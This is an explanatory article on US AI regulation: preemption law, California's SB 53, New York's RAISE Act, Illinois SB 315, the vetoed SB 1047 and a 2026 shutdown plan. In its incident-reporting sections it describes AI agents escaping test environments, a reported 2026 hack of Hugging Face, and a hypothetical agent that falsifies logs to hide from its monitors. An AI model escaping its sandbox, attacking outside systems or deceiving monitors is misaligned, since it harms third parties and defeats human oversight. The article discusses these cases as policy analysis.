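# State and federal regulation of AI development in the United States: bans, moratoria and transparency rules

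## Who can regulate AI development in the United States

The federal government and the fifty states can both regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, but the states have used this power more so far. Congress has passed no general AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey for lawmakers, found no federal law that prohibits AI or gives the government broad authority over how companies develop or use it. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the state sessions, reported that there was still no such law a year later.

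State legislatures have passed hundreds of AI laws. Most of them concern the use of AI, for example in hiring or in chatbots that talk to children. A few apply to the companies that build the most capable systems, and some lawmakers and litigants want to stop part of that work entirely. What a government can do about AI development depends on how companies build these systems and how the Constitution divides power.

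### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Few companies build them. Three of the best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in California, which gives the state unusual influence over the industry.

To train a model, a developer first buys or rents tens of thousands of specialized chips, sometimes many more, in data centers that can each draw as much electricity as a small city. State and local officials have a say over the land, the grid connection and, often, the cooling water that a data center needs. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 28 state data center laws enacted by July 1 of that year. Alabama's law created a Public Service Commission review of large electricity contracts, and Idaho's limited where data centers may buy cooling water. A state has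 firm authority over data centers within its borders, but a developer based there can train its model elsewhere.

States can also regulate a developer through employment law, which covers the researchers and engineers it needs in the state where they work. In 2026, Connecticut used employment law to give whistleblower protection to employees of frontier developers.

Training has two broad phases. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, code and images, while software adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. In the second, the developer trains the model further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and can use tools. Lawmakers often measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Several laws and bills set their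 threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take a little under four months. The measure is useful in a statute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is also crude, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing. A regulator who wants to check the figure needs records from the developer or the data center.

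Developers test models during and after training for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers, and for signs that the model evades instructions. A government can require tests, set their content or send in an outside auditor. Release is the last and most visible step. A company may offer the model as an online service, which it can later withdraw, or publish the trained model for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. It may also keep the model for its own staff, in which case a law that applies only on release does not take effect. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which opposes state rules on frontier models, has itself restricted or delayed the release of some on national-security grounds.

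### State and federal powers

States can regulate AI under their "police power," the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare that also lets them inspect restaurants and set building codes. The federal government has no such general power. It has the powers listed in the Constitution, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people, as Annenberg Classroom's *10th Amendment* explains.

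Congress's power over commerce between states is the listed power that matters most here, and it is very broad. In *Champion v. Ames* (1903), recounted in a Heritage Foundation essay, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a federal ban on carrying lottery tickets across state lines. The ruling is still good law, and it means that the power to regulate interstate commerce includes the power to prohibit it. A company that trains a model in one state and sells it in all fifty is engaged in interstate commerce on almost any reading, so Congress could, with enough votes, set safety rules for frontier models or forbid them.

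R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* argues that AI development and use involve interstate commerce far more than the technologies states regulated in earlier eras, and that many state laws will therefore face constitutional problems. The premise is sound, but Congress's power to regulate AI does not by itself remove the states' power to do so. Both can regulate the same company unless a federal law or a constitutional limit blocks the state's rules. One such limit is the Dormant Commerce Clause, which restrains state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade.

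One state's rule can also affect how developers operate in other states. A developer that must change its practices to sell in California may find it cheaper to change them everywhere. Critics object that this lets California set national standards for people who have no vote there (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *AI Regulation and Federalism*, 2025).

States can also act without an AI statute. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) describes how attorneys general have used older laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination. The Texas attorney general, for example, settled with a health care AI company that he had accused of making deceptive claims. Such laws address a product's effects on its users more than how a developer trains it.

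### Preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. This is called preemption, and Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) describe its forms in *Federal Preemption*.

In express preemption, the simplest kind of preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not legislate on some subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court held that this stopped a state from enforcing its own guidelines on how airlines advertise fares.

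Conflict preemption requires no such clause. It applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. In the Court's example of the first kind, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade the sale of those with less than 8%, no seller could comply with both, and the state rule would fall. In a case of the second kind, federal car safety rules let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. Because those rules limited what states could require as well as setting a minimum, the Court threw out a lawsuit under state law that would have made one manufacturer liable for leaving out a driver's airbag.

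Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when federal law so dominates a subject that even state rules consistent with it must give way. Aircraft noise is such a field, so a city under a flight path cannot simply impose its own curfew on jets. Nuclear safety is another, and two nuclear cases bear closely on AI because in both a state had blocked an activity outright. California had barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was adequate storage and disposal for spent fuel. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California was concerned with electricity supply and the plants' economics, which Congress had left to the states. In 2019 the Court also upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. A majority declined to examine the state's motive because mining on private land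 fell outside the federal regulator's authority.

The United States has no federal licensing system for AI, so a developer today would struggle to show that federal law occupies the field. If Congress created one, the California case suggests that a state's reasons for a pause could matter a good deal. A pause on data centers to protect the electricity supply would be easier to defend than a pause on training to prevent a catastrophe. Lawsuits for damages under state law might survive even if federal law blocked both kinds of pause. The Supreme Court upheld a punitive award under state law against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's plutonium contamination, even though nuclear safety was a federal field, partly because Congress had given people injured in nuclear accidents no other remedy.

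How much state law a federal preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. Courts read "related to" broadly and "covering", the word in the federal railroad safety law, more narrowly. Under that law, federal speed limits displaced a state claim that a train had gone too fast, but a claim about poor warning devices at the crossing survived. A clause against state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones blocks stricter state rules even where a company could easily follow both. Congress can also add a savings clause to protect chosen state laws. Congress cannot simply give orders to states, so a preemption clause has to work as a rule for private parties, for instance by giving airlines a federal right to set fares free of state control.

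When a federal statute's text is unclear, judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers. Adkins and colleagues show that this presumption is unreliable, since the Supreme Court has called it a cornerstone but has also decided many cases without mentioning it. Since a 2016 ruling, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have stopped applying the presumption to statutes with an express preemption clause. On conflict preemption, some justices, including Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, have moved in the states' favor and would stop striking down state laws merely as obstacles to federal purposes.

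All these forms of preemption require a federal law or a regulation issued under one, so a presidential order opposing state AI rules cannot preempt them by itself. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) concludes that only preemption enacted by Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws.

### Halts, conduct rules and transparency rules

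A development halt temporarily or permanently stops or caps the building of AI systems or of the computing capacity they need. The clearest examples so far apply to data centers. Brennen reports that by July 2026, dozens of cities had paused data center construction and a handful had banned it permanently. The Maine and New York legislatures had also passed pauses. Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

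A conduct rule allows AI development but regulates how the developer does it. It may require tests before release or an outside audit, or make the developer liable for harm. Illinois passed a bill in 2026 that requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) lists the bill among the year's main state actions.

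A transparency rule requires developers to publish or report what they do about safety but does not restrict what they build. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 are mostly of this type. They require developers to have a safety framework (a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks) and to report serious safety incidents to regulators.

Real statutes mix these kinds of rules. The Illinois bill adds audits to the same disclosure duties. California and New York require developers to assess risks, which already regulates conduct to some degree. A conduct rule can also halt development, whatever the statute is called, if it requires proof of safety that no developer knows how to give.

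People use "moratorium" for two opposite things, which makes it the most confusing of these terms. A moratorium on data centers or AI training restricts companies, while one on state AI laws restricts legislatures and leaves companies freer. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) uses the word in the second sense, for a proposed ten-year federal freeze on state rules aimed at AI, which the Senate later rejected. Legally, that freeze was express preemption. Brennen's article uses the word in both senses within a few paragraphs.

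### How much the states legislate

Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, and another 28 on data centers. By the same date in 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws and 27 data center laws, and those totals rose to 159 and 37 by the end of that year. The number of states enacting laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

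California was one of them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits and had yet to decide on others. The July count is therefore too low for the whole year.

These totals depend heavily on how each counter defines an AI law. For 2025, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws, and R Street counted more than 180 laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills, of which 20 had passed, because it included only measures that could affect how private companies develop and use AI. This narrower count is the most useful for a developer, though it still includes many rules on particular uses. The thousand state AI bills that people cite as a burden on AI research are mostly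 proposals that failed, along with rules for government offices, insurers and chatbot operators.

Few laws target the development of frontier models. Brennen's survey lists California's and New York's 2025 laws, the Illinois bill, and Connecticut's whistleblower provision. By comparison, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026.

Four questions help in judging any of these measures, whether statute, bill or lawsuit. The first is what it stops or requires, and at which step in making a model. The second is whom it covers, which could be every developer, only those above a computing threshold, or the owner of a building. The third is how much money and time developers would lose, and what benefits the public would forgo. The fourth is whether it will survive, since a court can strike down a state law under the Constitution, and Congress can override a state law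 even if every court has upheld it.

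## Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed general safety laws for developers of frontier models, and all three laws consist mainly of transparency rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) applies from January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages during 2027 and 2028. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. None of the three laws lets an official stop the training or release of a model because it is dangerous.

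### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, and commissioned a report to guide later legislation. That report, the June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, favored transparency partly because disclosure helps researchers study the safety of frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of nine sets of rules.

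Disclosure laws let a state regulate AI early without guessing at the right technical standard. Lawmakers know little about the technology because developers hold much of the expertise and because it can change a great deal between legislative sessions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Under a disclosure law, developers design their own safeguards but must disclose them and the evidence behind them. If the disclosures point to a danger, the legislature can use them to write a stricter rule.

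A company that writes its own safety report also chooses which tests to run and which results to emphasize, so disclosure alone is not enough. The California Report therefore also proposed having independent experts test models for safety problems and vulnerabilities. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues trace the phrase "trust but verify" to the report. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their safety practices, and government bodies verify what the companies say about them. In SB 53's preamble, the legislature also relies on whistleblowers and incident reports, which can reveal facts that a company would rather not publish.

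Lawmakers relied more on developers' own disclosures than on independent verification. According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before final passage. New York's bill began with a similar requirement, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition. In 2026, California enacted two laws on independent auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

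The reasoning also holds only if some time passes between the first warning and the first disaster. If a dangerous ability appears and causes great harm within a few months, a legislature that meets once a year will learn about it too late.

### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. A startup that lightly adapts another company's model is probably not covered, because the definition depends on the computing that the developer itself has used or plans to use.

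The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer," one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips but sold almost nothing therefore has lighter duties. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

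Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk." The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
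- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that was already public in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

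Critics told CalMatters (2025) that this definition is too narrow because it omits environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. Those harms come largely from particular uses of AI, which most state AI laws already address in some way. The single-incident rule leaves a more serious gap in a law about dangerous models. A model that caused $10 million of damage in each of 200 separate break-ins would do $2 billion of damage without reaching the threshold.

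### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft. It must also cover the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are adequate.

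The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must also produce a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a "system card," the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

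A company needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, but SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

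### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without authorization, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
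- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers a warning sign. The other three require that serious harm has already happened. Developers therefore don't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is hurt as a result, even though the theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of criminals or a hostile government.

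The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. The emergency office must produce an anonymized summary of incidents each year, beginning January 1, 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents. The act gives the office no power of its own to inspect a developer or test a model.

The whistleblower rules protect an employee who tells the authorities or a superior about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

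SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But SB 53 does not protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law, which matters because the act makes little dangerous conduct illegal.

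Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Grounds include a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. For the smallest of these, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

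### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature wrote its own bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to revise it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the bill's text with a version modeled on California's SB 53. Illinois also modeled its law, SB 315, on the California act, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

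The computing and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states, and so are the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, nearly word for word. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
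| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
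| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York's law (State Senate, *S. 8828*) differs from California's in two ways that could matter more than the deadlines. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which makes an empty framework easier to challenge. It also lets the office in charge issue regulations, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation, a general power that California's emergency office lacks.

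New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the program's costs. Although this is formally a ban on unregistered AI development, it is closer in practice to a business registration. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid share of the costs.

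The audit is Illinois's largest addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may insist on security measures such as a ban on copying. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, explains any material departure, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state.

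This audit checks whether a company followed its framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess the framework's quality, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak one.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was a rival bill that would have used the same kind of documents to shield developers from liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms," meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers that met these conditions would have been protected even if their negligence caused the kind of disaster these laws are meant to prevent.

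The two bills involve similar paperwork, but SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for publishing it, while SB 315 leaves their other legal duties intact and adds penalties for broken promises. As introduced, SB 3444 would also have let a developer with a similar protocol of its own qualify through a binding commitment to the European Union's safety requirements or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

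### When a test agent breaks into an outside system

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased frontier model on Monday, March 6, 2028, when all three laws apply in full. At 9 a.m. its staff learn that a test agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own) has left the test environment and broken into another company's server. The agent copied some files, but nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion.

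The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply because no one was injured, even though the company plainly lost control of the agent for a while. The second clause does not apply either, because nothing close to a catastrophe occurred.

The remaining possible ground for a report is deception. If the agent found an open network connection and used it, there was no deception, and the developer does not have to file an incident report in any of the three states. If the agent falsified its logs to hide the connection from the people monitoring it, the break-in may qualify. The developer could argue that it was running a hacking test and expected the agent to attack things, but that defense looks weak because the exception covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and a hacking test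 usually has another purpose. A stronger defense is that one break-in did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that there was a question.

If the incident does qualify, the developer must report it as follows:

- New York: to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9;
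- Illinois: to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General by the same hour;
- California: to the Office of Emergency Services by March 21.

Each report includes the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. If the agent had broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, all three laws would require the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

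Some duties apply even if the break-in is not reportable. If the developer assesses whether its internal use of the model poses a catastrophic risk, it must send a summary to all three states on the regular schedule. If it materially changes its safety framework in response, it must publish the change and the reason within 30 days. If the developer promised in its framework to isolate test agents from the internet and did not do so, it risks a penalty in each state for violating the framework. None of the three acts requires the developer to tell the company whose server the agent entered.

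In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In the same article, Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original, stricter bill.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have changed the outcome, because both states copied California's definition of an incident. New York's regulators can try to fix the definition by rule. California's Department of Technology reviews each year who counts as a frontier developer, but not what counts as an incident, so changing the definition there probably requires a new law.

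In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), an act it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The first year of compliance

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any state required them. According to SB 53's preamble, publishing one was already an industry practice, but a mandate was needed because reporting was uneven. The fact that developers have frameworks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law works. It would be better evidence if frameworks became more specific, or if companies delayed a release because they had not met their own conditions.

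An early dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The model had raised unusual concerns about its hacking ability. A watchdog group claimed that the release violated SB 53, and OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance." Fortune (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the act, with possible fines in the millions of dollars. The group could make its accusation because the act requires developers to publish documents that others can compare with their conduct. But the group cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53's penalty clause, so the next step depends on the Attorney General.

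The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because individual reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. That summary will be hard to interpret, because a count of zero could mean that developers kept their models under control, that they failed to notice incidents, or that the definition excluded what they noticed. The Hugging Face case makes the last explanation plausible.

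The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses company practice rather than legal compliance, gave failing grades to three companies: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last, although the European Union regulates AI safety more heavily than any American state. Large differences between developers persist, as one would expect under laws that set no minimum. The rankings cannot show what SB 53 has changed, because they cover few companies and many other things influence those companies.

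Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. The result was the first cross-company assessment of the risks from internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The California Report called for this kind of check, but because no law requires it, a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

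### Can a company's own promises serve as a legal standard?

One objection to these laws is that companies set their own standards. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures it requires. A developer could write an undemanding framework and follow it, or weaken a demanding one. For example, a company could replace a promise to stop training when a model passes a certain threshold with a promise to consider stopping. SB 53 would require the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the model may have passed the threshold by then, and the state cannot reject the change.

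Defenders reply that published promises are now enforceable. Before 2026, a company that broke a voluntary commitment risked mainly its reputation. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaking a published commitment or making a misleading statement about it, without proving that anyone was harmed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* adds that published frameworks give regulators a written record to use if a safety claim later turns out false or incomplete. It argues that developers therefore have only weak incentives to mislead, but concedes that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. Illinois's audit addresses part of that concern from 2028.

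A company's promises in its safety framework are easier to enforce when they are specific. A court can decide whether a company ran a test that its framework required before release, but would have much more trouble with a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards. A more precise framework therefore makes it easier to sue the company for breaking it, which gives companies and their lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York's requirement for detail should counter that incentive once the RAISE Act applies in January 2027, and the state's regulators may be able to add more pressure.

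So the laws can make a careful company keep its word and can expose a careless one that makes concrete promises. They do little about a company that promises almost nothing, except show customers, journalists and legislators how little it has promised. The effect of that disclosure depends on whether those people act on it.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a research group that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey also credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against broadening the definition of reportable incidents, since a category such as an agent breaking into someone else's computer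 will not go out of date quickly.

CSIS reaches a similar view by comparing the state laws with European, international and industry rules. It finds growing agreement on four requirements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. The strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law, and CSIS suggests that Congress could use these laws as a blueprint. Their passage shows much about which rules can pass but little about which prevent accidents, because a rule may pass precisely because it requires what companies already do. CSIS also notes that the European rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

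Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are the most invested in SB 53's success, and several contributors have since taken related jobs, including one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic. They still call the act only a first step. They think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think it needs a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human input. Much of that work would happen inside a company before any release, when SB 53 requires little more than a description of the company's approach and a confidential summary every three months.

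## California's plan for shutdown orders and limits on self-improving AI

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that California set safety standards for AI developers and require independent tests of their models. It also asked for the power to order a dangerous model shut down and to cap recursive self-improvement. SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in 2025, includes none of these measures. Legislators introduced bills based on the recommendations on December 7 but had not voted on them as of December 8. Several of the ideas first appeared in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

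### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to some costly modifications of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model.

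The bill required the developer to test before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and barred release if the risk was unreasonable. Starting in 2026, the developer would have needed a yearly outside audit. According to the LegiPlex digest, a state consortium would also have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

The liability rules were much harsher than those in SB 53. A developer had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could reach $10 million. The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an order to stop,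 but no official could shut down a model without going to court.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, supported the bill. Supporters argued that the leading companies had already promised to run safety tests, so the bill mostly made those promises binding. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier safety and that a state law could drive engineers and startups out of California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown duty would discourage companies from publishing models for others to build on. Wiener's amendments partly addressed her second objection by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the late changes, concluded that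 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The dispute over liability was about what "reasonable care" would mean. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a company is not liable merely because somebody misuses its product. But no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, so a developer might have learned what the law required only from a jury's verdict after a disaster.

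Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing, but agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

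His point about size is correct, but it supports adding rules for smaller models more than it supports leaving the largest ones without any. The objection about use applies well to hiring or medical software, but poorly when the danger comes from the model's own abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, which do not depend on what the customer bought it for.

### The September 2026 order

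SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down but would not have to keep that ability.

Then, in 2026, AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The governor's office counted dozens of such incidents. In the best known, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an evaluation inside the company. No customer had yet put the agents to a high-risk use, so a law based on use alone would not have covered the attack.

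On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch." A governor's order directs state agencies but cannot create new legal duties for private companies, so the order mainly started work that the legislature would have to finish. It convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

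The order also told agencies to put two new laws into effect faster. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law lets the state stop a model, but both matter to the shutdown plan because California has few experts of its own and would rely on these organizations to identify dangerous AI systems.

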